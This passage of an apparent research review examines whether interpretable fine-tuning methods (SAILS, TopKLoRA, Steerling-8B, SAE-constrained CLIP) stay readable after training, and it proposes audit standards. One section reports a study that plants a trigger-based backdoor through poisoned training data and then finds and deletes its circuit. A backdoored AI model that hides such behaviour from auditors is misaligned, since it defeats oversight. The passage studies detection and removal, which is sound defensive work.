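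A small number of individual features also match far better than chance. Depending on the layer and rank, 0.2% to 0.6% of features (roughly 40 to 100 per dictionary) have a cosine above 0.3 with some feature of the base model. Random directions would practically never reach 0.3, which is 18 standard deviations from zero.

For a typical feature, a score at chance level still means that no single base feature resembles it. It probably isn't a mixture of a few base features either, because an equal mixture of $n$ perpendicular directions has a cosine of $1/\sqrt n$ with each of them, which is 0.5 for four directions and 0.25 for sixteen. But chance-level scores could also arise if many of the 16,384 features never became active during training. SAEs usually start from random directions, and inactive features may stay close to them, in which case they would match at chance level whatever the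 adapter had learned. Prasanth K names a comparison between two SAEs trained separately on the base model as a priority for future work. This comparison would show how often features match without an adapter.

The reconstruction errors do not depend on the mistaken baseline. On text that neither the adapters nor the SAEs had seen in training, the new SAEs' errors were 34% to 65% of the length of the adapter's change, which means they captured 58% to 88% of its squared length. The change therefore has a regular structure that a sparse dictionary can learn. The base model's SAEs had errors of 113% to 246%.

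The base model's directions may still be able to express the change despite those larger errors. Its SAEs were trained on whole activations, so their bias terms may outweigh a much smaller input. The errors are consistent with this explanation, as they were largest in layer 5, where the average change had a length of about 20, and much smaller in layer 38, where the length was over 300.

The model also gave identical outputs on test prompts with and without the adapters, which Prasanth K considers the study's main limitation. The adapters' features may be new, but the tests showed no new behaviour that they could explain.

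## Methods that keep meaning fixed throughout training

Ordinary fine-tuning does not require a model to keep using an existing direction or feature in the same way. Other methods apply a constraint throughout training, which makes them a useful comparison for adapters that are interpretable only at the start. The constraint may apply to the weights, the activations or the way components combine, but training can still change anything left unconstrained.

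### Freezing the labelled directions

The simplest constraint is to freeze the labelled weights. If the engineer puts her labelled directions into the columns of $B$ and trains only $A$, the refusal adapter can add only combinations of $b_1$ ("refusal") and $b_2$ ("legal language"). The columns keep a cosine of 1 with their starting directions, and the spans still overlap by 100%. On any prompt, an auditor can read off how much "refusal" and how much "legal language" the adapter added. A SAILS adapter trained this way would have an average angle of 0° instead of 41° to 54°. But training still changes the rows of $A$, which determine which inputs trigger each direction.

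Freezing guarantees more if only one layer has an adapter. The input $x$ then comes from unchanged earlier layers, so the engineer can find out what $a_1$ responds to by running the original model on many texts. The later layers are also unchanged, so a steering test on the original model still shows what happens when the adapter adds $b_1$ to the same activation. If several layers have adapters, neither guarantee holds, because the other adapters can change what $x$ contains and how later layers respond to $b_1$.

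Some existing adapters freeze weights to save memory but don't label them. LoRA-FA freezes $A$ and trains $B$. If the rows of $A$ were labelled, this would fix what each component detects but not what it writes. LoRA-XS takes both matrices from the pretrained weights, freezes them, and trains only a small $r \times r$ matrix $R$ between them, so the adapter adds $BRAx$. If an engineer labelled both frozen matrices, an auditor could read $R$ as a table, with only 256 entries at rank 16. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ would give how strongly the adapter writes output concept $i$ when it detects input concept $j$.

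Freezing $B$ limits what the adapter can learn, because the gradient of $A$ is $B^{\top}G$, which contains only the part of $G$ that lies in the labelled span. At rank 16, that span covers 0.7% of the dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. If the task needs the adapter to write something perpendicular to every labelled direction, $A$ receives no gradient and learns nothing. Adding more labelled directions widens the span, but 2,304 independent ones would span the whole space and no longer restrict anything. In Singh and colleagues' tests, a fixed random $A$ did much worse than a trained one, though well-chosen directions might narrow the gap.

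### Pulling labelled examples towards an axis

A penalty lets the weights move but charges for departures from the intended meaning. In Sparse Concept Anchoring, Fraser and Wielopolski use one to reserve an axis for red in their colour networks, which compress each colour into four or five numbers and scale the result to length one. For examples labelled "red", the loss includes

$$1 - \hat z \cdot v_{\text{red}},$$

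where $\hat z$ is the compressed colour and $v_{\text{red}}$ is the first axis. The penalty is 0 on the axis, 0.5 at an angle of 60° and 1 at a right angle. On average only 83 of 96,064 training examples carried the label. Another term spreads the colours out by penalizing the 100th power of the cosine between each pair. A cosine of 0.99 costs 0.37 and one of 0.9 costs 0.00003, so the term separates near-duplicates and ignores the rest.

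Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks of each design, and all of them learned the intended arrangement. They then tested whether the axis really represented red by setting every weight into and out of it to zero. The table gives the resulting increase in reconstruction error for one network of each design. A network that replaced the colour with a random one would show an increase of about 0.33.

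| Colour | Labelled examples pulled towards the axis | Same, with all colours also pushed away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the training penalty only pulled labelled reds toward an axis, deleting "red" also deleted cyan. Cyan is opposite red on the colour wheel and had probably settled at the negative end of the same axis. The label "red" described only one end of the axis, even though the penalty had worked on every labelled example. Pushing all colours away from the axis, while pulling the labelled reds back more strongly, kept the axis free for red.

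Fraser and Wielopolski also tried a reversible intervention, which subtracts an activation's component along the red axis. It raised the error for red by 0.28 and left the error for cyan unchanged. The published formula would also subtract cyan's negative component, so the experiment probably subtracted only positive components.

They chose the networks for these tests partly because the interventions were most selective in them. This choice made little difference for the reversible intervention, where similarity to red explained 99% of the variation in error in the chosen network and an average of 95% across all 60 networks.

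Anchoring did not visibly reduce accuracy here, since the reconstruction error before any intervention was 0.00. But a colour consists of only three numbers, so a network with four or five dimensions has room to reserve one for an anchored concept. A language model that represents more concepts than it has dimensions cannot give each one its own axis. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest anchoring only a few concepts that matter for safety.

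### Keeping a feature dictionary valid

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, protect a whole dictionary at once. CLIP is a model that matches images with text. They trained an SAE on the original model's image representations, froze it, and used it to restrict fine-tuning on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. If fine-tuning changes an image's representation by $\Delta r$ and its feature activities by $\Delta s$, they penalize

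$$\lVert \Delta r - W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta s \rVert^2.$$

The penalty is stricter than they describe. They say it keeps changes inside the dictionary's span, but that span is normally the whole space, so this alone would restrict little. Because the decoder is linear, the expression inside the bars equals the SAE's reconstruction error after fine-tuning minus its error before. The penalty therefore discourages changes to the part of each representation that the dictionary could not reconstruct.

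A further penalty applies to activating features that were inactive on the same image in the original model. If "ladder" and "red paint" were active on a photograph of a fire engine, fine-tuning can double the activity of "ladder" without incurring this penalty, but turning on "tree" is penalized. The SAE always keeps a fixed number of features active, so dropping an old feature means activating a new one, and the penalty discourages both. Unlike the published SAILS penalty, these terms are zero if the model stays unchanged.

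The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning, with averaging the original and fine-tuned weights, and with a plain penalty on $\lVert \Delta r \rVert^2$. The last column gives average accuracy on four altered versions of ImageNet, including one made up of sketches.

| Training | Variance the old SAE misses | Old features still active | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on altered versions |
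|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22% | 100% | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 128% | 19% | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Weight averaging | 65% | 43% | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Plain distance penalty | 23% | 67% | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE penalty | 25% | 78% | 82.9% | 64.6% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the old dictionary reconstructed the representations worse than a constant guess would. The plain penalty, which uses no features, fixed almost all of this and matched the SAE penalty's accuracy to within the variation between runs. The SAE penalty did preserve more features, 78% compared with 67%. It may also help more when the original model is weak. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the original model scored 11.0, the plain penalty 34.7 and the SAE penalty 38.1, with the SAE penalty's score varying by 1.6 between runs.

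Morelli and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an image of a pirate ship that the original model classified as a schooner. The schooner feature was the most active, followed by one for pirate ships. Fine-tuning with the SAE penalty reversed their order and corrected the classification, and both features kept their meaning on this image.

The guarantee is still limited, because more than a fifth of the old features were lost. The finished model also classifies images without the SAE, so it can use the quarter of the variance that the dictionary does not capture. And the penalty allows any feature that was already active to become stronger, including a harmful one. If a "ruler" feature was active on photographs of skin cancer from the beginning, a classifier could learn to rely on it without being penalized. An auditor would have a good chance of noticing this, though, since the feature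 would still have its old name.

### Separate components without names

TopKLoRA builds its constraint into the adapter's formula, without a labelled starting point or an extra loss term. Suppose an adapter has four components and keeps the two most active. For one token, the rows of $A$ give $(3, -1, 0.5, 2)$. The ReLU turns this into $(3, 0, 0.5, 2)$, the top-$k$ step leaves $(3, 0, 0, 2)$, and the adapter adds $3b_1 + 2b_4$. For another token, it might add $4b_2 + b_3$. The formula keeps the components separate throughout training, although training can change any of them.

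Masiak and colleagues tested whether such components make a trained behaviour easier to find and remove. They taught three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to follow instructions. About 5% of the training examples also planted a backdoor, a fixed unwanted reply to any prompt that begins with a particular tag. They then looked for the circuit, the set of components across all the adapters that produced this reply.

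They compared the same prompts with and without the tag, ranked the components by how much they contributed to the difference, and tested increasingly large sets of the top-ranked components. A circuit passed if removing it made the reply disappear (necessity) and keeping only that circuit preserved the reply (sufficiency). They did not redo the top-$k$ selection after deleting components, so no other component took a deleted one's place. For sufficiency, any loss compared with the intact model had to be within two standard errors of zero.

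Setting the circuit to zero then removed the reply on at least 99.9% of new prompts in every model. Ordinary LoRA adapters also had circuits that passed, but these were much larger. The table gives medians over five training runs, with ordinary LoRA first and TopKLoRA second in each pair.

| Model and layers with adapters | Circuit as share of adapter | Backdoor still works after deleting a random set of equal size | Instruction-following gain kept after deleting the circuit |
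|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, one layer | 89%, 22% | 0%, 97% | 0%, 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, nine layers | 69%, 7% | 0%, 100% | 28%, 98% |
| Gemma 2 2B, all layers | 41%, 3% | 80%, 100% | 102%, 103% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, one layer | 97%, 68% | 0%, 0% | 1%, 9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, nine layers | 91%, 23% | 0%, 92% | 32%, 103% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, all layers | 58%, 10% | 0%, 100% | 104%, 102% |

At best, TopKLoRA's circuits were about a tenth the size of ordinary LoRA's. Size matters because in most of the ordinary adapters, deleting a random set of components as large as the circuit also stopped the backdoor, so passing the necessity test was little evidence that the circuit's particular components mattered. TopKLoRA's circuits were specific in five of the six settings. But sparsity alone did not make removing a circuit harmless. When these two models had adapters in only one layer, deleting the circuit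 destroyed most of what the model had learned about following instructions.

To check the search, Masiak and colleagues trained further models in which they knew where the backdoor was. They let the backdoor examples update only the first few components of each adapter, while ordinary examples could update all of them. When the backdoor examples could update eight of every 64 components, a median of 98% of the circuit found by the search was in those components, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. In models trained without this restriction, the figure was 11%. Controlling which examples can update a component is one way to give it a description, "shaped by the backdoor data", that remains true throughout training.

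Several different circuits can also pass both tests in the same model, so an explanation based on one of them may leave out others that work equally well. Keeping all the permitted components and removing the rest of the adapter reproduced the backdoor in only two of the eleven models, but keeping a smaller selection of those components worked in all eleven. Some of the permitted components outside that selection evidently suppressed the reply once the rest of the adapter was gone.

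None of this shows what a component means. Three per cent of the largest Gemma adapter is still about 400 components, and Masiak and colleagues treat them as unnamed parts. The search also needs pairs of prompts with and without the trigger, so an auditor who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no such pairs to use. Masiak and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the trigger in advance is often unrealistic.

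### Named concepts in a model with eight billion parameters

Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, trains with named concepts from the beginning. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a layer just before the output that splits the model's activation $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

The first part, $\hat k$, is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts. The second, $\hat u$, is a similar sum for 101,196 initially unnamed concepts that the model discovers during training. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible next token splits in the same way, and a user can see which concepts raised it. When someone asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, the leading concepts include "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

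The split is exact only because the residual is defined as whatever $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ leave out of $h$. Suppose $h = (4, 3)$ and a token's score is the sum of the two entries, which is 7. If $\hat k = (1, 0)$ and $\hat u = (2, 1)$, the residual is $(1, 2)$, and the three parts contribute 1, 3 and 3 to the score. Replacing the vectors for the named concepts with random ones would change the residual, but the total would still be 7. An exact split is therefore not evidence that the concepts are named correctly or that the model relies on those concepts.

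Guide Labs measures reliance on concepts by adding up the absolute contributions of the named concepts, the discovered concepts and the residual, then taking the share that comes from concepts. In the finished base model this share is 87.6%, which leaves 12.4% for the residual. The measure counts named and discovered concepts together, so the share would be the same even if nearly all of it came from discovered concepts, which have no names. Absolute values can also hide cancellation. If the named concepts contribute $+10$, the discovered ones $-10$ and the residual $+1$, the concepts' share is 95%, but their contributions cancel and the total score equals the residual's contribution.

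An earlier paper, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), described a design with no residual in the path to the output, so every prediction had to pass through concepts. Guide Labs later tested a model of about 1.5 billion parameters with and without the residual. Removing it raised the concepts' share to 100% by definition, but accuracy on a test of common-sense text completion fell from about 36% to 31%. Steerling-8B kept the residual, but its training switches it off at random so that the model learns not to depend on it.

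The other drawbacks are harder to judge. The concept layer makes up 4% of the model's parameters, and Guide Labs had to annotate 1.5 trillion tokens of text. Among smaller models trained with and without the layer, those with it performed slightly worse, and the difference did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size range from 48.2% to 67.3%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the comparison doesn't show how much interpretability lowers performance.

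### How Guide Labs checked the labels

A language model tagged 44 million passages, an algorithm grouped the tags into concepts, and the language model named each concept. Guide Labs tested whether people could recognize 100 of these concepts by showing annotators only the words that were unusually common in each concept's passages. In 55% of responses the annotators found a recognizable concept, and in 17% they found the words incoherent or noisy.

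Annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the automatic names averaged 3.98 and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how Guide Labs chose them. These ratings are good evidence that most names fit the annotated text, but the test involved only the text and the names, so it provides no evidence about Steerling-8B.

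Inside the model, the concept loss checks whether each concept is active in the right passages. The annotations cover whole passages, so if $k_t$ is a concept's activity on token $t$, the loss compares the label with

$$1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t),$$

the probability that the concept appears at least once. A concept with an activity of 0.99 on a single comma satisfies this almost perfectly. So, to a lesser degree, does one with an activity of 0.01 on each of 150 tokens, which gives a probability of 0.78. The loss rewards finding the right passage but doesn't tie "sports" to the words about sport.

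Steerling-8B's concept loss on new text is 0.002. A loss this low doesn't by itself show that the model detects concepts well, because the annotation system assigned only about eight of 33,732 concepts to each passage. If the loss is an average over concepts and all concepts are equally common, a detector that ignored the text and always gave each concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also score about 0.002. AUC is more informative here because such a detector would score only 50%. Ismail and colleagues found that AUC for concept detection stayed level across three model sizes.

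In a separate test, Guide Labs found the tokens whose scores each named concept raises most and asked a language model to rate from 1 to 5 how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77, where 3 means that many tokens were off topic and 4 means that most of them fitted.

### Concepts that look right without doing the work

Training on labels may make a concept activate in the right places without making the model use it for what its name describes. Guide Labs accepts that a concept can leak, and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender.

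An experiment with the smaller model showed that the concept loss alone was not enough to give the concepts the effects that their names describe. For part of the training, Guide Labs replaced the model's own concept activities with the true annotations before computing the output. The vector for "sports" could then affect the output only in passages about sport, which pushed it towards making suitable words more likely. In one run the rate of replacement fell to one half and stayed there, and in another it fell to zero. Both runs applied the concept loss throughout, but the rating for how well the concepts' tokens matched their names reached about 3.7 in the first and stalled near 2.6 in the second. Language performance was the same in both runs, so ordinary benchmarks did not reveal this difference.

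Steerling-8B kept the rate at one half until the end of its main training, then lowered it to zero over a further 150 billion tokens. The rating hardly changed, from 3.73 to 3.77. This suggests that a concept's effect can outlast the constraint that produced it. However, the same run included short phases that directly rewarded concepts for making words associated with their names more likely, and the concept loss still applied the rest of the time. Either may have helped keep the rating steady.

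Steering gives more direct evidence of what the concepts do. Before the extra training, Guide Labs added the vectors of 72 randomly chosen concepts to the model's activations as it generated text. A language model then rated from 0 to 2 how strongly each text expressed the intended concept. The average was 0.03 without steering, 0.91 when the prompt described the concept, and 1.07 with steering. The vectors therefore generally had the effect expected from their names, although steered text was less fluent than prompted text. About a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, never became active however strongly the researchers steered.

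Later steering scores warrant more caution because the extra training rewarded the model for responding to steering. But in a controlled comparison, the score was 1.21 after 10 billion tokens of extra training without that reward and 1.24 with it, so most of the effect did not come from the reward.

Even so, steering shows only that a concept can change the output when someone manipulates it. The model might normally write about sport using discovered concepts and the residual, with little contribution from the named concept. Guide Labs tries to prevent this duplication by penalizing correlation between the named and discovered parts. That correlation stayed near zero for the first two thirds of the main training and then rose sharply, so the two parts had begun to carry some of the same information. To test how much ordinary predictions depend on a named concept, researchers could remove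 it while the model processes passages about its subject, then do the same with an unrelated concept that is equally active, and compare how much the predictions worsen. The leakage measures for concept bottleneck models could then show whether the named concept's activity carries information that its name doesn't describe.

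## Standards for calling a trained model interpretable

Labels for a model's components usually come with a score for how well they fit. Some common scores are almost as high for components that have learned little or nothing, so a high score is weak evidence that a trained model is interpretable.

### High scores from random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of several language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers. They trained SAEs on the original and randomized versions, and had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE. The language model then used each description to judge whether the feature had really been active on marked tokens in a set of texts.

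In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random weights as for trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a token got a new random input vector. Descriptions probably score well on a random network because it still produces similar activations whenever the same word, such as "doctor", appears in the input. An SAE can pick up that pattern, so "the word doctor" can accurately describe a feature even though the network has learned nothing about medicine.

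Another measure did separate trained models from randomized ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active only on "doctor" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over "doctor", "nurse", "clinic" and "hospital" has 2 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract concepts. In randomized models, it was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex with depth.

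Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, restricted the SAE and left the language model unchanged. They trained SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B, with decoder directions that started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. Descriptions of the resulting features predicted where they were active with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE of the same type. The restricted SAE also did at least as well as the ordinary one on an editing test, in which researchers try to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

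Freezing the directions completely did more damage. The editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62, and in another type of SAE the share of variance explained fell from 85% to 58%. So the tests can at least partly detect fully random directions. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37°, so training could supply up to 36% of its squared length.

Those decoder directions stayed within 37° of a meaningless starting point, while the SAILS span turned by an average of 41° in the same language model. Yet the features with those decoder directions ended up with accurate descriptions. The encoder, which trained freely, determined when each feature was active. Closeness to a meaningful start therefore doesn't show that a feature got its meaning from that start.

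Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions to count how many an SAE found. When some directions were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the directions found were common ones, so an SAE would be especially likely to miss a rare but dangerous concept. Korznikov and colleagues present all this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

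### Labels that fit only the test

A label can also pass because the test is too easy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their SAILS paper that automatic descriptions can create an illusion of interpretability, because they have high recall but poor precision. A description may cover every text on which a feature is active, but also many on which it is inactive.

A test of a component's label should include inactive texts that fit the label, or use texts in their natural proportions. Otherwise, a label that is too broad can score well. Korznikov and colleagues tested descriptions on 50 texts that activated a feature and 50 random texts that did not. Suppose a component is active on one text in 1,000, and its label, "legal language", fits 20 in 1,000, including the active one. On such a test, someone using the label to predict which texts were active would be right about all 50 active texts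 and wrong about roughly one of the others, for an accuracy of about 99%. In ordinary text, the component would be active on only one in 20 of the texts that fit the label.

The choice of texts can also mislead because explanations of a neuron may change with the dataset. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) cites 2021 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues as evidence of this. For example, a component that seems to detect ethics in conversations about crime might seem to detect contracts in a collection of court records.

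Labels based on when a component is active can also miss what it adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both when a prompt asks about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it asks about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. The automatic description of when this neuron is active doesn't mention John, so someone who read only that description would think the two uses were unrelated.

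Good descriptions are also a poor guide to which components can control a model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and measured both how well their features could be described and how well those features steered the model. The rank correlation between the two was 0.30. In a random pair of these SAEs, the one with the better descriptions also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers selected the features that steered best, the correlation disappeared.

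Most of these tests use a language model as the reader, so they don't show whether labels help a person. Guide Labs recruited people to judge whether concept names fitted a set of texts, but that doesn't show whether the names help anyone predict the model. An engineer could test this by showing two groups the same prompts and component activities, giving one group the real labels and the other the same labels in shuffled order, and asking both whether the chatbot will refuse. If the group with the real labels is right 74% of the time and the other group 73%, the labels barely help people predict refusals.

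### Why a readable start needs an ordinary twin

Suppose the engineer labels the components of her trained refusal adapter and finds that 80 out of 100 have a clear meaning. She can't yet credit the readable start for this result, because an adapter with an ordinary start might have done just as well. Several findings from 2026 make this a serious possibility.

In October 2026, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary neurons, the hidden units in a network's MLP blocks, are mostly readable as they are. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of these units have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. The figures come from preliminary audits and depend on how many weak activations one counts. For instance, a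 neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

Others have reached similar conclusions using different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), reports that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. Shone and Dunlap, whose work Anthropic published, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

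These findings don't settle whether anyone can read a whole model, because a person might understand any one of the neurons it uses and still have far too many to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

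Still, given these findings, we can't credit a readable start for a trained model's readability without a comparison. The natural comparison is a twin model trained on the same data with the same settings but from an ordinary start. If 78 of the twin's 100 components are readable, the special start accounts for at most about two of the engineer's 80. Fine-tuning may also carry readable parts over without any special start. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their base versions neuron by neuron and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining.

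The twin of a LoRA adapter could well be less readable than ordinary neurons. Each neuron applies its own nonlinearity, which keeps it distinct from its neighbours, while the components of ordinary LoRA can mix freely. A readable start might therefore make a real difference to an adapter's readability, but this would have to be measured.

The engineer should examine both models with the same tools. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Models and tools have improved since then, so the engineer would learn little about the effect of a new adapter's starting point by comparing the adapter with an old published score.

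### A proposed standard: the claim and the movement

The following tests are a proposal, not an established standard. An engineer who wants to call her trained model interpretable would first state whether she claims that a direction, a span, a component or the whole model is readable, since each claim needs different evidence.

To call a direction interpretable, a researcher has to show that one column of $B$ still has its labelled effect. To call a span interpretable, she has to show that the columns together still cover the labelled concepts, even if no single column matches any of them. A claim about a component also covers the row of $A$ that activates it. A claim about the model requires showing that the labelled components account for the behaviour in question. SAILS mixed thousands of features before training began, so even at the start its labels could describe only a span.

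Next she would measure how far the labelled part has moved, and compare the result with chance and with a twin. The twin's columns need to start in random directions, with the same length as the labelled ones. Ordinary LoRA can't serve as the twin because its $B$ matrix has no starting span to measure movement from.

Suppose the labelled span keeps 57% of its overlap, and random spans keep between 54% and 58% over five training runs. Then the labels had no visible effect on how much overlap persisted, even though both results are far above chance. If the random spans kept only 20%, that would be evidence that training preserved the labelled directions in particular.

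A comparison run can also prevent the opposite mistake of reading too much into movement. Masiak and colleagues describe an example from work on adapters with a single component. One group of researchers had linked a sudden turn in the component's output direction to the moment a model became broadly malicious, but another group later found the same turn when training on harmless data.

### Relabelling the components and intervening on them

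Then a person or language model that has not seen the old labels should describe the final components. This reader would get texts that activate each component and examples of what the component adds to the output. The engineer would mix in components from the twin without saying which are which. The reader would separately describe what each component detects and what it adds, because a single description can miss a lot, as the neuron that adds "John" shows.

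Blind relabelling matters because people easily see a meaning they expect. In one published example, a SAILS model's response to a request for drug-smuggling instructions begins with a question about the user's favourite superhero. Wang and colleagues list changing the subject among the model's ways of refusing. A reader who knew that the adapter started from features for ethics and law might label the responsible component "refuses illegal requests", while a reader who didn't might label it "changes the subject", which would be a better guide to what the model will do next.

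Another reader can then try to match the old labels to the new descriptions. If there are 16 of each, random matching would produce one correct match on average, and four or more only about 2% of the time. Twelve correct matches would be good evidence that the old labels still apply. If there were only two, the engineer should discard the old labels, although the new descriptions might still be good.

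A label can go out of date and still sound plausible. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. An early label for this neuron would have been correct at the time, and the neuron's history explains how it got its later role, but the label would be wrong for the trained model.

The labels also need causal evidence from the final model. The engineer would test whether the components labelled "refusal" are necessary and sufficient for refusals, as Masiak and colleagues did for their backdoor. She would repeat both tests on randomly chosen sets with the same number of components from each layer.

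The random sets should also contribute a similar amount to the model's activations, because removing a component that is almost never active will change little, whatever its label. The engineer would check behaviours the label doesn't mention as well. If removing "refusal" also stops the chatbot from answering in complete sentences, the label is too narrow.

Comparison with a twin also shows directly how close a repaired model comes to one that never learned the backdoor. Masiak and colleagues deleted the backdoor's circuit from backdoored models, then compared them with twins trained without any poisoned examples. On a five-point scale for following instructions, models with adapters in nine layers scored 0.08 points below their clean twins, and models with adapters in every layer scored 0.03 points above them. With an adapter in only one layer, the deletion lowered the score by 1.10 points.

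The engineer would also test for leakage by checking whether the activity of the "data privacy" component still predicts refusals among prompts with the same privacy annotation. As a control, she would shuffle the activities among those prompts and repeat the analysis. If the real activities predict refusals 70% of the time and the shuffled ones 52%, the component contains useful information about refusals beyond what is in its label.

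### Working out coverage

A component can pass every one of these tests and still explain very little of what training changed. The standard therefore requires a figure for coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{result with only the labelled part} - \text{result before training}}{\text{result after training} - \text{result before training}}.$$

Suppose training raises the share of harmful requests that the chatbot refuses from 50% to 95%. The engineer splits the trained update into the part inside the labelled starting span and the part outside it. With only the inside part, the chatbot refuses 65% of harmful requests. The coverage is

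$$\frac{65 - 50}{95 - 50} = \frac{15}{45} \approx 33\%.$$

The labelled span can reproduce a third of the improvement by itself. This is an upper limit for the labels, because someone still has to show that the individual labels are accurate.

She should also run the outside part alone, because the two figures need not add up to 100%. If the outside part gives 85% refusals, its coverage is $35/45$, or 78%, and the total is 111%. The model must then refuse some requests with either part alone, so a reader who sees only the labelled part would miss a second mechanism. If the outside part gives 55% refusals instead, its coverage is 11% and the total is 44%. The remaining 56% of the improvement appears only when both parts are present.

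Coverage also differs between behaviours. Suppose the same training raised refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 12%, and the labelled part of the adapter alone raises them only to 3%. The labelled part then accounts for 1 of the 10 percentage points, so its coverage of this side effect is 10%. An engineer who reported only the 33% would leave out that her labels explain little of the increase in refusals.

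An average over ordinary text can't replace these separate figures. On each token, Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active parts of a model, and the loss rose by 2.9%. This is strong evidence that few neurons matter at a time. But a backdoor that responds to one prompt in a million would hardly affect the average loss, so we can't conclude from the small rise that the neurons they kept explain every important behaviour.

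### New inputs and further training

The engineer should repeat the relabelling, the interventions and the coverage measurement on prompts from a different source. Replying to Goodfire's work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that interpretability research began partly because models can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations. A label tested only on familiar text provides little protection against such behaviour.

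The number of prompts limits what a test that finds no failures can establish. If a deleted backdoor never reappears in 1,000 prompts, it could still reappear in up to 0.3% of prompts of that kind, at 95% confidence. With the 4,000 prompts that Masiak and colleagues used for their larger check, the limit falls to 0.075%. Neither figure applies to other kinds of prompts, such as ones with a differently worded trigger.

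The engineer should repeat her checks after any further training. Companies often fine-tune a model that others have already fine-tuned, and each round of fine-tuning can change what the components do. She could train a copy of her model on an unrelated task and see which labels still hold. She should also check whether the training reactivates components she had switched off. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making models forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it rather than remove it.

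### Three systems and three verdicts

The table applies the proposed tests to three systems: the version of SAILS without a penalty, the soft concept bottleneck model that Kalampalikis and colleagues trained jointly on pictures of clothing, and TopKLoRA. "Not reported" means the published work doesn't include the test, so the system might still pass it.

| Test | SAILS | Soft CBM | TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
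| States what is readable | Failed: claims "built-in interpretability" for a mixed span | Passed: each score has a named concept | Passed: claims a circuit for one behaviour, with unnamed components |
| Movement against chance and a twin | Not reported: gives the movement without either comparison | Does not apply: names come from the concept loss | Does not apply: no labelled start |
| Blind relabelling | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
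| Intervention in the final model | Not reported: the steering test used the original model | Failed: inserting true concepts lowers accuracy | Passed: circuits beat random sets in five of six settings |
| Extra information | Not reported | Failed: 31 points more accurate than true concepts allow | Does not apply until components have names |
| Coverage | Not reported | Failed: 91% accuracy, but only 60% from true concepts | Passed for the backdoor: the circuit alone reproduces it |
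| New inputs | Not reported for the labels | Not reported for other kinds of picture | Passed on new prompts with the same trigger |
| Further training | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

An auditor could use such results to reach one of three verdicts. The verdict is **readable start only** when a model's labels were accurate before training but nobody has shown that they describe the final components. SAILS fits this verdict, although its readable start was a span. It was compared with ordinary LoRA on safety and general skills, but not on how readable the final adapters were.

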